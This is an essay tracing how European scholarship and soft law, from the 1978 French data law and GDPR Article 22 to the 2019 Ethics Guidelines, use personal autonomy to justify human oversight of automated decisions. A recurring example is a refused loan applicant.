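# Human autonomy as the reason for human oversight of AI in European scholarship and soft law

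## Human oversight, personal autonomy and the argument that links them

Human oversight of artificial intelligence is an arrangement in which a person can monitor an AI system, intervene in it, override its output or stop it. European policymakers have called for such oversight since the late 2010s, and one prominent reason they give is personal autonomy. Personal autonomy is a person's capacity and opportunity to govern their life by reasons and values they accept as their own. EU documents also call this "self-determination".

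Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025) observe in *Better together?* that scholars often present oversight as a way to preserve autonomy in this sense, and that non-binding EU documents such as the 2019 Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI do too. The oversight article of the AI Act, the EU's binding 2024 regulation on AI, instead aims to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. The autonomy justification is therefore found mainly in scholarship and non-binding guidance.

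### A refused loan

A bank uses a scoring system to estimate how likely each loan applicant is to repay. One applicant, who wants the money to open a repair shop, scores below the bank's threshold, and the bank refuses her application. A bank employee has the authority to read her file and overturn the refusal. The applicant is the *decision subject*, the person the decision is about. The employee is the *overseer*, the person whose job is to supervise the system or review its outputs.

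*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), lists credit approvals, social benefits, medical diagnoses and recruitment among the consequential decisions that organisations increasingly automate. The EDPS monitors how EU institutions handle personal data. As the European Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019) summarises it, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation already lets people who face a solely automated decision obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. To contest a decision is to challenge it in a way that obliges the decision-maker to reconsider.

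Similar rights exist beyond Europe. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) covers 41 policy documents, of which 20 restrict solely automated decisions. A common safeguard among them is a right to have a human inspect the decision and consider altering it. The reviewer only has to consider a change, so an applicant who was refused may well be refused again.

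### What counts as oversight

The 2019 Guidelines name three arrangements for human oversight, which the European Commission defined in a footnote to a policy paper published the same day. *Human-in-the-loop* means that a person intervenes in every decision cycle. At the bank, an employee would sign off on each application before any letter went out. The Commission added that in many cases this is neither possible nor desirable. It would be impractical, for example, for a lender that receives a hundred thousand small applications a year.

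*Human-on-the-loop* means that people can intervene during the design of the system and then monitor its operation. Bank staff would help set the threshold, watch the refusal figures and step in if, say, refusals in one district suddenly doubled. *Human-in-command* means, more broadly, that someone oversees the system's whole activity, including its economic, social, legal and ethical effects, and decides when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all. The bank's board might decide not to use the scoring system for business loans, or let it approve applications but never refuse them.

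The employee in the example fits this scheme awkwardly. He sees only the refusals that someone brings back to the bank, which is far from every decision cycle. The Commission also listed the ability to override a decision under human-in-command, alongside the choice not to use the system. Researchers use the labels differently. In *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025), humans on the loop are supervisors who intervene only when necessary, which describes the employee fairly well. The paper also uses human-out-of-the-loop for systems that run without any human input. A label alone therefore does not establish whether the applicant can find anyone with the power to reverse her refusal.

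One person is seldom enough to oversee an AI system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides oversight into at least three layers: people who correct single outputs in real time, developers who monitor the system's aggregate behaviour and retrain or redesign it, and compliance officers who enforce regulations and contracts. In the loan example, an employee reviewing one application cannot tell that the system refuses too many people from one group, while an analyst with a year of data can see this but does not correct individual decisions as they are made.

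### Two meanings of "autonomy"

Engineers and lawmakers also use "autonomy" for a property of machines. *Humanwashing* (2026) points out that a 2023 UK government white paper and the AI Act both define AI partly by its autonomy. This *system autonomy* is the degree to which a machine operates without human input. Sahlgren and Laitinen, in *What does it mean for AI systems to respect human autonomy?*, call it functional autonomy and note that robot vacuum cleaners have it. They consider human autonomy more demanding because it involves assessing reasons for action and pursuing what one considers valuable. According to *Safeguarding Autonomy* (2025), European regulations often invoke human autonomy without an agreed definition, although every theory of it includes a capacity for self-determination. Philosophers disagree about what else it requires.

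Reducing a machine's autonomy does not necessarily increase a person's. Suppose the bank had no software and a clerk added up points on a printed card, refusing everyone who scored below sixty. The card has no system autonomy, but the applicant is no better off. (The EDPS likewise counts systems that merely apply fixed rules as automated decision-making.) Conversely, a machine that runs unattended for hours may free its owner to do something she cares about more. A case for oversight therefore has to show how a particular use of a machine affects a particular person's ability to run her life.

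### Why guidance without legal force matters

The documents that make this case are mostly *soft law*, meaning guidelines, communications, declarations and resolutions that are not legally binding but shape policy and later law. Smuha (2019), in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*, recounts how the Commission set up the independent High-Level Expert Group on AI in June 2018 and asked it for ethics guidelines and policy recommendations. When the Guidelines appeared, the Commission stated that they created no new legal obligations.

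The Commission endorsed the expert group's seven requirements and encouraged developers, suppliers and users of AI to apply them, and wording from soft law tends to reappear in later statutes. *Human oversight of AI systems*, a legal commentary published by In Principle, quotes recital 27 of the AI Act, which restates the group's principle that AI should respect "human dignity and personal autonomy". Recitals explain the reasons for a law but do not impose duties. The autonomy language therefore appears in the part of the Act that courts and companies use to interpret the rules, while the article that requires oversight is worded around risk.

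### The autonomy rationale in four steps

"Human agency and oversight" comes first among the seven requirements in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the official summary of the Guidelines. The summary merely sets the two ideas side by side: AI should let people make informed decisions, and "at the same time" there should be proper oversight. The Commission's policy paper supplies the link in a single sentence, to the effect that oversight helps to ensure that AI does not undermine human autonomy or cause other adverse effects. Written out in full, the *autonomy rationale* runs like this:

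1. Personal autonomy deserves protection.
2. Automated decisions threaten it.
3. A human with the power to intervene removes or reduces the threat.
4. So organisations that automate decisions should have such a human.

Few people in European policy dispute the moral claim that autonomy deserves protection. They may still disagree about how heavily to weigh autonomy against, for instance, cheaper credit for everyone else.

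The claim that automated decisions threaten autonomy is largely empirical, though it depends on what counts as a threat. Sahlgren and Laitinen include money and information among the prerequisites of autonomy. A refused loan applicant loses the money and may also lack information, since she may never learn why she was refused. They also describe predictions that reproduce stereotypes as a failure to regard people as capable of self-determination. But a refusal from a human loan officer would cost her the same money. The argument supports *human* oversight only if the threat comes from the automation and not just from the refusal. It might come from an opaque score, or from a system that ignores anything outside its data. Anyone can check whether a given bank's system has these faults, and some human loan officers have them too.

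The claim that a human reduces the threat is also empirical, and most of the argument's practical force depends on it. It matters whether the employee reverses mistaken refusals and whether the applicant knows that he exists. The EDPS warns that a decision is in effect automated when the operator accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it. This tendency to rely too much on a machine's output is called *automation bias*. There is also a conceptual worry that even when the employee thinks hard about the file, he is the one who decides, so how his judgment adds to the applicant's self-government needs some explaining.

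The conclusion is again a moral claim, and it follows only with the further premise that no other measure would protect autonomy as well without unacceptable drawbacks. Sahlgren and Laitinen give a reason to doubt that premise. They hold that most conflicts between AI and autonomy arise from contingent design features, such as a lack of transparency, and that better design can remove them. If they are right, the bank might do more for the applicant by explaining the score and letting her correct her data than by hiring a reviewer. The Commission itself allowed for some substitution, writing that the less oversight a human can exercise, the more extensive the testing and the stricter the governance should be.

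### Whose autonomy

The autonomy discussed so far is the applicant's. The word can refer to the autonomy of at least four groups of people, and the loan affects all of them.

*Decision subjects* are people like the applicant, whose prospects depend on the output. *Overseers* also have autonomy at stake. The employee may have full authority on paper but follow the score out of habit. Sahlgren and Laitinen would class this as cognitive heteronomy, which means willingly deferring to something else instead of using one's own judgment. A third group is *people who use AI for their own ends*. Before she went to the bank, the applicant may have asked a budgeting app how much to borrow, and the app may have nudged her towards a larger sum. The fourth group is *citizens*, who govern themselves together and can decide through their parliaments whether banks may score people this way and on what data.

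A measure that helps one group may not help another. *Towards a multi-stakeholder value-based assessment framework for algorithmic systems* (2022) has separate criteria for respect for human autonomy, citizens' power to decide, and decision subjects' ability to opt out of an automated decision. An opt-out would help a credit applicant without giving the public any more say over credit scoring. A statute would give the public that say, but it might take effect years too late to help the applicant.

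The Commission's wording leans towards users. Its 2019 paper asked that AI help individuals to make better choices "in accordance with their goals", with the wellbeing of "the user" at the centre. This fits the budgeting app but fits the loan poorly, because the user of the scoring system is the bank, not the applicant. The four-step argument can therefore fail unnoticed. If the threat is to the autonomy of users and the remedy is a reviewer for decision subjects, the steps concern different people and the conclusion does not follow.

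### Other reasons for the same employee

Autonomy has competitors, and a policymaker could drop it altogether and still want the employee at his desk.

The most common alternative reason for oversight is accuracy and safety. Gaube and colleagues distinguish three ways an overseer can reduce harm, each more demanding than the last. He can take over when the system reaches the limits of its competence, perhaps because the applicant's income comes from three countries. He can detect errors, such as a debt that belongs to someone with the same name. Finally, he and the system together can outperform either alone, which requires him to step in when the score is wrong and accept it when it is right. Corrêa and colleagues also count bias among the errors a human might catch, but concede that overseers may rely too much on the system or lack the time and knowledge to challenge it.

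Accountability is a separate reason for oversight. An AI system has no legal personality, so nobody can hold it liable, and Corrêa and colleagues argue that oversight helps by assigning responsibility to people who can answer for the result. The EDPS warns that an organisation may appoint a human overseer to deflect blame from itself.

Arguments from dignity start from the "object formula", which, as *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) explains, prohibits treating people as mere objects for the goals of others. The worry about full automation is that it usually leaves no room for further information about the person and her situation. *Personal Data as a Human Right* (2026) concludes that humans should keep the final say or a power of review in certain decisions, including credit approval. Corrêa and colleagues' case for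 empathy is similar because it also calls for someone who can take individual circumstances into account. Dignity and autonomy overlap here but are distinct, since the bank could treat the applicant as a mere number while she still had plenty of other ways to finance her shop.

Legitimacy concerns the right to exercise power over others and the duty to justify its use. It applies most naturally to public authorities. If no official can defend a tax office's decision, the office has a more serious legitimacy problem than a private lender would have in the same position.

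The last reason, public trust, is openly about policy and economics. The Commission called trust a prerequisite for its approach to AI and hoped that an ethical reputation would give European companies a competitive advantage. This is the only reason on the list that an ineffective overseer could satisfy, at least for a while, because a human's presence in the process may reassure customers even if that person never reviews a case.

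These reasons would lead the bank to hire different people. For accuracy, it would want a good credit analyst, and for accountability, somebody senior enough to answer for the outcome. For dignity, it would want someone with time to listen, who may be neither a good analyst nor senior.

### Valued for its effects, or in itself

Most current definitions value human involvement as a means to an end. Gaube and colleagues judge the effectiveness of oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The EDPS calls oversight "meaningful" when it improves the quality of decisions and "effective" when it has a tangible, positive impact on outcomes. Under both definitions, oversight by an employee who never improves a decision serves no purpose.

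Suppose the bank's system made no mistakes and gave every applicant a clear explanation. Someone who values human involvement only for its effects should then say that the applicant has no claim to it, unless the bank has overlooked some effect. Others would still want a human involved. Corrêa and colleagues describe human involvement as a normative and political choice that societies might still make if machines could carry out all the oversight themselves. Dignity comes closest to supporting that position, but even the object formula is partly about effects. The complaint was that the decision left out personal information, and an employee who reads only the score adds none.

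In its four-step form, the autonomy rationale is a claim about effects, namely that a human removes or reduces a threat. It could be revised to hold that being judged by a machine alone is itself the injury. Studies of error rates would then no longer count against it, although evidence that employees sign whatever the system proposes still would. This version would be much harder to defend morally, because its defender would have to show that a correct and well-explained refusal from a machine wrongs the applicant's autonomy in a way that the same refusal from a human stranger does not.

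## 1978–2018: Data protection law and the decision made by machine alone

France restricted fully automated decisions in 1978, forty years before the European Commission set up its expert group on AI. The rule spread to every member state through EU data protection law, and it is the origin of the right to human intervention that a refused loan applicant can invoke today. Lawmakers gave several reasons for the rule but seldom named personal autonomy among them.

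### The French law of 1978

In 1974 the French press reported on SAFARI, a government project to link all public files on citizens through a single identifier for each person. The outcry led to a data protection law. The government's 1976 draft included a rule on automated decisions that covered only courts and public administrations, and parliament extended it to private bodies (Djeffal, 2020, *The Normative Potential of the European Rule on Automated Decisions*).

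The final text, the Sénat's *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés* (1977), prohibits administrative and private decisions that assess human behaviour on the sole basis of a computed personality profile. The rule for court decisions omits the word "sole", so a judge could not rely on such a profile even in part. A French bank in 1978 could not have refused the repair-shop loan on the profile alone, but an employee could have weighed it along with the rest of the file.

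The reasons appear in a 1977 report to the Senate, which Djeffal summarises. Its rapporteur, Jacques Thyraud, pointed to "crime coefficients" in the United States and saw a risk that decisions would lose their "humane character". He also warned of a "flight from responsibility in the face of the computer", above all where deciding a case means interpreting the law. The first worry is closest to a concern for dignity, and the second is a fear that officials will defer to machines. The report conceded that human decisions might be "fallible" too, so accuracy was not the main concern. Djeffal notes that these worries concerned a distant future more than any system then in use.

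Autonomy is easier to find in other articles of the same law. Article 1 provides that computing must serve every citizen and must not harm human identity, human rights, privacy or individual and public liberties. Article 3 lets people learn and contest the information and reasoning behind automated results used against them. The applicant can therefore act on her own behalf, whereas the ban on purely automated decisions only governs what the bank does internally.

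### Self-determination in the German census case

The early German data protection laws had no rule on automated decisions. Germany contributed the vocabulary of self-determination, which its Federal Constitutional Court brought into data protection in December 1983, when it ruled on citizens' challenge to a law ordering a national census. The Court accepted most of the questionnaire but struck down provisions that let authorities compare the answers with local population registers and pass them on for other purposes.

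The Court based the ruling on a right to "informational self-determination", which it derived from the constitution's guarantees of human dignity and the free development of personality. Under this right, each person decides, in principle, when and within what limits to disclose facts about her life. The Court reasoned that people who cannot tell what others know about them may be unable to plan and decide freely. Someone who expects the authorities to record her presence at a political meeting may stay home, which the Court considered a loss to democracy as well as to her.

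This is a full autonomy argument, and the clearest of the period. But it concerns the collection and use of data, and does not require a human to make the decisions. A bank clerk who reads an applicant's medical history without permission violates her informational self-determination just as a program would. The Court did think computers made the danger worse, because they could assemble scattered facts into a personality profile that the person could not adequately check. Its remedies were limits on the purposes for which authorities could use data, duties to inform people, and independent data protection commissioners. The commissioners are human overseers, but they supervise institutions and do not review each decision.

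So the judgment alone cannot support the autonomy rationale for human oversight. Anyone who cites it for that purpose still has to explain why control over one's data should include a claim to a human decision-maker.

### Article 15 and the interest in taking part

On 18 July 1990 the European Commission sent the Council a package of data protection proposals. Its *Amended proposal for a Council Directive on the protection of individuals* (1992) describes the package's aim as the free movement of data within the Community, with a high level of protection as the means. One provision, which later became Article 15 of the 1995 Data Protection Directive, closely followed the French rule. It gave people a right not to be subject to administrative or private decisions that assessed their conduct solely through an automatically generated profile.

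In *Minding the machine*, Bygrave (2000) quotes the Commission's 1990 explanation that the provision was meant to protect a person's interest "in participating in the making of decisions which are of importance to him". The Commission feared that powerful institutions would make decisions based on a person's "data shadow" alone, leaving that person unable to influence those decisions.

This reason comes closer to personal autonomy than the other official reasons for restricting automated decisions, since having a say in important decisions about one's life is plausibly part of governing it. But human oversight does not guarantee the applicant a say, because an employee can silently reread her file and confirm the refusal without giving her any part in the decision.

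By 1992 the Commission had added a different reason. It wrote that a result produced by sophisticated software has "an apparently objective and incontrovertible character", and that a human decision-maker may give it too much weight, "thus abdicating his own responsibilities". The same fear had appeared in France in 1977, and EU lawmakers later wrote a warning about automation bias into Article 14 of the AI Act. But this reason doesn't fit well with a rule about decisions made *solely* by machine, because the danger arises only when a human is involved. A bank could satisfy a literal version of the rule by employing someone who gives the software's results too much weight.

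Bygrave avoids this result by reading "solely" in a relative sense. He would apply Article 15 wherever nobody exercises real influence on the outcome, even if an organisation formally attributes the decision to a person who never actively assessed the computer's result. He also finds in the Commission's remarks a concern for dignity, because the data image displaces the actual person. He argues that the insult of being judged by a machine might, in some circumstances, itself be a significant effect under Article 15. This comes close to treating the machine's judgment as the injury, but it is Bygrave's interpretation, and the Commission's passages on participation and responsibility do not mention dignity.

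The drafts and final text, in an appendix to Djeffal's article, also show how little weight participation carried in the end. The 1992 draft allowed automated decisions in connection with a contract if the person's request had been satisfied or if there were safeguards, which "must include" arrangements for defending her point of view. The final Directive mentions such arrangements only as an example of a suitable safeguard, after the words "such as". Neither text lists human intervention among the safeguards.

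Bygrave uses a bank loan to illustrate an odd consequence of the exception for satisfied requests. An automated service offers someone a loan on terms she finds attractive. Had the program considered more of her circumstances, she would have qualified for a larger loan on better terms. She is content with a decision that is objectively wrong. Because she got what she asked for, the decision may fall outside her Article 15 right, leaving her with no protection against the error and no chance to take part in the decision.

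The European Parliament also wanted to allow automated assessments that the person had requested or agreed to, but the Commission rejected consent as an exception. If autonomy had been the main reason for the rule, that refusal would need defending, because an applicant who prefers a quick answer from a machine is making a choice about her own life. One possible defence is that people who need credit have little real choice about a bank's terms, which would fit the Commission's worry about powerful institutions.

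Member states then implemented Article 15 in different ways. Some prohibited the decisions outright, and others gave individuals a right to object. Italy prohibited them for courts and public administration and gave people a qualified right to object to private ones. Bygrave considered both prohibition and a right to object compatible with the Directive. A right to object leaves the choice with the applicant but is of little use if she has never heard of it. Even if she objected successfully, the bank would only have to critically review the factors behind the decision, and it could keep them all.

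### Jones on Europe and the United States

*The right to a human in the loop* (Jones, 2017) compares how European and American lawmakers came to treat automation in data protection and privacy law. Jones finds that European law provides a right to a human in the loop, meant to protect the data subject's dignity, while American law promotes full automation and presents computers as fair and objective.

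The comparison shows that automated decisions do not self-evidently threaten autonomy. A European lawmaker may see a decision based only on a program's data as disrespectful, while an American who distrusts loan officers may value it because an officer who met the applicant might hold her accent against her.

The alarm over American crime coefficients in the French report of 1977 fits Jones's account well. The Commission's explanations of 1990 and 1992 fit it less well, because they concern taking part in decisions and officials shirking responsibility. "Dignity" describes the European tradition as a whole, but not every lawmaker in it gave dignity as a reason. The transatlantic contrast has also weakened since Jones wrote, because American law, especially in criminal justice, has begun to move towards a right to a human decision.

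In another article, Jones criticises laws that focus on automation and neglect the relationship between people and machines. She borrows the point from Lisanne Bainbridge, who observed in 1983 that automation designed to make an operator's life easier could make it harder. Lawmakers can repeat the mistake if they check only whether a person is present and ignore what that person can still do with the system in place.

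### Article 22 and the reasons in recital 71

The EU adopted the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) in 2016 to replace the Directive, and it has applied since May 2018. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article makes exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. The consent exception, which the Commission had rejected in 1992, is the part of the article that best fits an autonomy rationale.

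Article 22 gives people the right to human intervention, to be heard and to contest the decision where an organisation relies on a contract or on consent. The 1995 Directive had not mentioned human intervention as a safeguard. It entered the drafts in 2012 as one example of a suitable measure, and by 2016 it was compulsory in these cases. For decisions authorised by law, Article 22 leaves the choice of safeguards to the legislature concerned.

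The European Parliament's 2014 version covered profiling with significant effects that was "solely or predominantly" automated, and required a human assessment with an explanation of the result. The final article contains neither element. A bank whose employee glanced at each score before approving it would have had a much weaker case for calling the decision human if "predominantly" had stayed in the text.

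Recital 71, which accompanies Article 22, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. Its reasons are fairness, transparency, accuracy and non-discrimination. It says organisations should use appropriate statistical procedures, correct inaccurate data, minimise the risk of errors and prevent discriminatory effects, most of which are ways to improve the machine. The recital also lists human intervention and an explanation of the decision among the safeguards, but it does not mention autonomy, dignity or the danger of deference. Two years before the expert group began its work, the EU's main rule on automated decisions therefore rested on the quality of the decision.

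Djeffal reads the article's broad wording as a duty to design the whole system around the rights, freedoms and legitimate interests of the people it affects, with human intervention as only one of the safeguards. Even transparency may sometimes be the wrong safeguard. If a tax office explained how its software selects returns for closer inspection, fraudsters could learn to avoid inspection, and independent oversight might protect taxpayers better.

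Adam-Prassl (2026) is far more pessimistic in *The Right to a Human Decision*. He examines the motives for the right, from accurate decisions to individual dignity, and concludes that it "has failed on all counts". He wants the law to foster human agency instead, by involving people before, after and above the loop and by giving them other means to contest decisions. His verdict is sweeping, but it is hard to dispute his point that a right with several purposes needs more than the presence of a human to fulfil them.

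### More than a "token gesture"

The GDPR does not specify how much a human must do before a decision stops being "solely" automated. The Article 29 Working Party, in which the EU's national data protection authorities then cooperated, addressed this in guidelines of October 2017, revised in February 2018. Under the guidelines, oversight of the decision must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The person overseeing it needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. An organisation whose staff routinely apply automated profiles without any real influence on the result is still making solely automated decisions.

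Bygrave had read "solely" in essentially the same way in 2000, and the Conseil d'État, France's highest administrative court and an adviser to the government, had reached a similar view in a 2014 study. A written question in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, cited the Conseil's recommendation that human intervention be real and not merely formal.

The guidelines are soft law, and they are the first EU-level text in this history to describe what a reviewer must be capable of. They directly address the Commission's 1992 worry about deferential officials. They are meant to stop organisations from evading Article 22 by inventing human involvement. They do not base the standard for reviewers on the autonomy of the person concerned, and a reviewer could meet it without speaking to her.

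The applicant may have more say in the decision if the bank's employee reviews it after the refusal rather than before. If he properly examines the loan application before the refusal, the decision is no longer solely automated, so Article 22 does not apply and she loses its rights to express her view and contest the outcome. If he reviews the decision only afterwards, at her request, she keeps those rights, and under the guidelines he should take into account any further information she provides.

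### The passenger data and SCHUFA judgments

The EU's Court of Justice has since dealt with human review in two important cases. In C-817/19, the Ligue des droits humains, a Belgian human rights organisation, challenged Belgium's law implementing the EU directive on passenger name records (PNR), the booking data that airlines hold. Under the directive, authorities automatically compare passengers with databases and preset criteria to identify possible terrorists and serious criminals. Staff must then review each match individually.

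In June 2022 the Court upheld the directive but interpreted it strictly. It noted that individual review had found at least five out of six people flagged by the automated comparison in 2018 and 2019 to be false matches. It therefore required member states to give reviewers clear and precise rules for checking matches by objective criteria and avoiding discrimination. When the reviewer's result differs from the machine's, the authorities must give preference to the reviewer's.

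The Court also ruled out self-learning systems that change their own assessment criteria without human intervention. It reasoned that nobody might be able to establish why such a system had matched a passenger, who could then lose the right to an effective judicial remedy. The Court's grounds were accuracy, non-discrimination and access to a court, together with the rights to privacy and data protection, which the whole scheme restricts. It did not derive the need for human review from the passenger's autonomy, although being able to challenge a match in court gives her more control over her situation.

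Case C-634/21 closely resembles the loan example. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave a lender information about a woman, and the lender then refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and asked it to delete incorrect entries. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated scores and that lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in protection, because Article 22 would not cover the agency, which did not grant or refuse loans, and the lender would usually be unable to explain the score.

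A bank therefore cannot keep a credit agency's score outside Article 22 by having an employee review it before the bank sends a refusal. If the employee normally follows the score, the score itself is legally the agency's decision, and the agency needs a contract, a law or explicit consent to justify it. The Court referred to recital 71's concern with errors and discrimination but did not set a standard for how a reviewer should work.

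Corrêa and colleagues cite both judgments as linking human intervention to fair decisions. The PNR judgment directly supports this, because the Court spelled out how review should catch false and discriminatory matches. Support from the SCHUFA judgment is only indirect, since the dispute was about which company had made the decision.

### The proposal to reword Article 22

In November 2025 the Commission proposed new wording for Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify EU digital law. The article would open by stating that organisations may make solely automated decisions if one of the three existing exceptions applies, instead of with a right "not to be subject to" such decisions. An automated decision could count as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it.

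The change in the contract exception matters more than the new opening. The Working Party had interpreted necessity narrowly in its guidelines, so a bank whose staff could reasonably decide on loans would struggle to show that it needed a machine. Under the proposal, having staff who could decide would no longer count against the bank. An applicant would keep her right to human intervention after a refusal, because the Commission did not change that paragraph.

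The Commission's proposal needs the agreement of both the European Parliament and the Council, and until they agree, the GDPR's 2016 wording applies. The proposal is hard to reconcile with the view that a purely automated decision is an affront to dignity, since that objection is strongest where a human could have decided instead. It is easier to reconcile with recital 71, because if the aim is to avoid errors and discrimination, an accurate system with a human available for complaints may be good enough.

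## 2018–2019: Expert groups make autonomy the reason for oversight

The GDPR requires human intervention in some automated decisions, but recital 71 justifies its safeguards by the quality of the decision. The claim that people must oversee AI because human autonomy needs protection developed instead in a series of non-binding texts between February 2017 and April 2019. These texts borrow from one another, sometimes word for word, so comparing their wording shows where autonomy and oversight were linked.

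### The European Parliament's robotics resolution

The European Parliament's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) is a resolution asking the Commission to propose legislation, mainly on who pays when a robot causes damage. It mentions both personal autonomy and human control but does not connect them.

In a recital about design, Parliament wanted developers to preserve "the dignity, autonomy and self-determination of the individual", especially in care, companionship and medical devices. The typical beneficiary would be an elderly person with a care robot at home.

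Two recitals later, Parliament gave another reason for human control. It called for "the possibility of human control and verification" because algorithms affect the choices that businesses, internet users and public authorities make in their final decisions. In the case of the refused loan, this concern is about the bank employee's judgment, not the applicant's control over her own life. A later paragraph calls it essential that humans control intelligent machines "at all times", again without mentioning autonomy.

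Parliament also defined a robot's autonomy as the ability to take decisions and carry them out without external control. It called this autonomy "of a purely technological nature", which distinguishes it from personal autonomy.

Parliament chose four principles from medical ethics for its ethical framework: beneficence, non-maleficence, autonomy and justice. The European Parliament's summary of the resolution places them in an annexed code of conduct. A legal blog, barnoldlaw (2017), reproduced the code a month before the vote. That version defines autonomy as being able to make "an informed, un-coerced decision" about the terms on which one deals with robots. The man with the care robot can make such a decision, but a loan applicant does not negotiate terms with a scoring system and may not know that the bank uses one.

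### The European Group on Ethics and the word "autonomous"

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies is an independent body that advises the Commission. Its *Statement on Artificial Intelligence, Robotics and 'Autonomous' Systems* (2018) puts "autonomous" in quotation marks whenever the word is applied to machines. The group argued that autonomy is the capacity of persons to legislate for themselves, which means thinking up and choosing the norms they will follow and setting their own goals. It typically involves self-awareness and acting on one's own reasons and values. Only human beings are autonomous in this sense, and the group called it "somewhat of a misnomer" to use the word for an artefact, however advanced.

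The group concluded that machines cannot have the moral standing of persons and that nobody can shift moral responsibility onto them. Neither conclusion implies that a human must supervise any particular machine, so the group needed further arguments for human control, which it based on dignity, autonomy and responsibility.

Its most direct argument is based on dignity. The members wrote that because people have dignity, there must be room for "meaningful human intervention and participation" in any matter that concerns them. They considered it unethical to manage people as one manages objects or data. This argument applies to the loan applicant because the bank is managing her.

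The argument from autonomy is less direct. The group wrote that human freedom "translates into human responsibility and thus control over and knowledge about" autonomous systems, since these must not impair people's freedom to set their own standards and live by them. In its view, people must remain able to choose "whether, when and how to delegate" to these systems. Users also need the systems to be transparent and predictable, because they could not otherwise intervene or shut them down when they thought morality required it.

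This argument derives human control from autonomy, a connection Parliament had not made a year earlier. Free people are responsible for what they do, and they can be responsible only for what they control. The argument therefore concerns the person in charge. A driver needs working brakes because she is responsible for her car. A pedestrian also benefits from the brakes, but his interest is in safety. The loan applicant, like the pedestrian, is affected by a system but not in charge of it.

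The group borrowed the principle of "meaningful human control" from the debate on autonomous weapons for its argument from responsibility, crediting the campaign organisation Article 36. The principle is that humans, not computers, should ultimately remain in control and thus be morally responsible. The group noted that the software in such weapons differs little from civilian software, but it did not settle what meaningful control consists of and said that this question now needed attention. It also asked whether people would become moral "crumple zones", inserted into a system "just to absorb liability", which suggests it recognised that an overseer can be present without being in control.

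The statement also applies autonomy to people as citizens. Its principle of democracy links dignity and autonomy to democratic self-determination, and the group wanted public debate to decide the main questions about regulating AI. As a voter, the applicant would then have a say in whether banks may score people, though not in her own case.

### AI4People and the power to delegate

In November 2018, Floridi, Cowls and colleagues reported the findings of AI4People, a project of the European think tank Atomium-EISMD, in *AI4People—An Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society*. They compared existing lists of principles, including the European Group on Ethics' list, and sorted the entries under five headings. Atomium-EISMD explains that four of the five are established principles of medical ethics, the same four that Parliament had used. The fifth, explicability, covers whether people can understand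 a system and who is accountable for it.

The medical principles go back to Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* is the standard textbook account. In medicine, respect for autonomy means that a patient decides about her own treatment, and doctors put it into practice through informed consent. She may refuse an operation that her surgeon rightly thinks best, but the principle does not entitle her to a human surgeon instead of a machine.

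Floridi and colleagues changed the principle to fit AI. They observed that patients usually lose autonomy against their will, for instance because illness takes away their capacity to decide, whereas people who adopt AI willingly hand over some of their decisions. Respecting autonomy then means balancing the decisions people keep with those they delegate. The heading in Atomium-EISMD's *AI4People’s Ethical Framework for a Good AI Society* (2019) is "Autonomy: the power to decide (whether to decide)".

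The article also calls this "meta-autonomy", or a "decide-to-delegate" model. People keep the power to choose which decisions to make themselves, and they may delegate others when a reason such as efficacy outweighs the loss of control. Any delegation should remain overridable in principle, just as a pilot can switch off the autopilot and fly the aircraft herself.

On this account, oversight exists so that people can take back the power they delegate. A pilot who cannot see what the autopilot is doing, or cannot disengage it, has given up her power for good. The account is more permissive than Parliament's demand for control at all times, because a pilot who never touches the controls keeps her autonomy as long as she could take over. Its weakness is that it requires only that she could do so "in principle". After ten years of automated flights, she may still be able to switch off the autopilot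 but no longer have the skill to fly the plane herself.

The delegation model is harder to apply to bank lending than to a cockpit, because the loan applicant has delegated nothing. The lending decision belonged to the bank, which delegated it to software. The power to revoke that delegation lets the bank overrule its own system, but it helps the applicant only if the bank uses it in her favour. Floridi and colleagues acknowledged that the capacity to decide what to delegate is unevenly distributed in society, and they left the consequences to be addressed under the principle of justice.

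One way to include the loan applicant is to treat society as delegating the decision. APC, an internet policy association, summarises a framework with the same five principles and says that powers we delegate "as societies or individuals" should be delegated with consent. Parliaments could then give or refuse consent to automated lending on everyone's behalf. But this argument relies on the autonomy of citizens, and it supports legislation more than having an employee review individual cases.

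### The draft of December 2018

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence had 52 members, including Floridi and several of his AI4People co-authors. Its *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) appeared on 18 December, less than a month after the AI4People article. The draft adopted all five of the article's principles, with full credit, but not its delegation model. The members summarised AI4People's principle of autonomy as respect for people's self-determination and choice.

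The experts derived the principle of autonomy from dignity. They reasoned that because every human being has value, people should be free to make choices about their own lives, and that informed consent puts this freedom into practice. This reasoning is taken almost unchanged from medical ethics. They defined autonomy as "freedom from subordination to, or coercion by, AI systems" and wrote that people interacting with AI must keep "full and effective self-determination over themselves". Consumers and users would therefore have the right to decide whether to be subject to AI decision-making, to know about any interaction with AI, to opt out and to withdraw.

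Those rights would have helped the applicant a good deal, if she counts as a consumer of the scoring system. She could have declined the score at the outset and asked the bank to assess her some other way. A footnote also mentions a right for workers to decide, individually and collectively, how AI operates in the workplace, and possible protection for employees' own decision-making capabilities.

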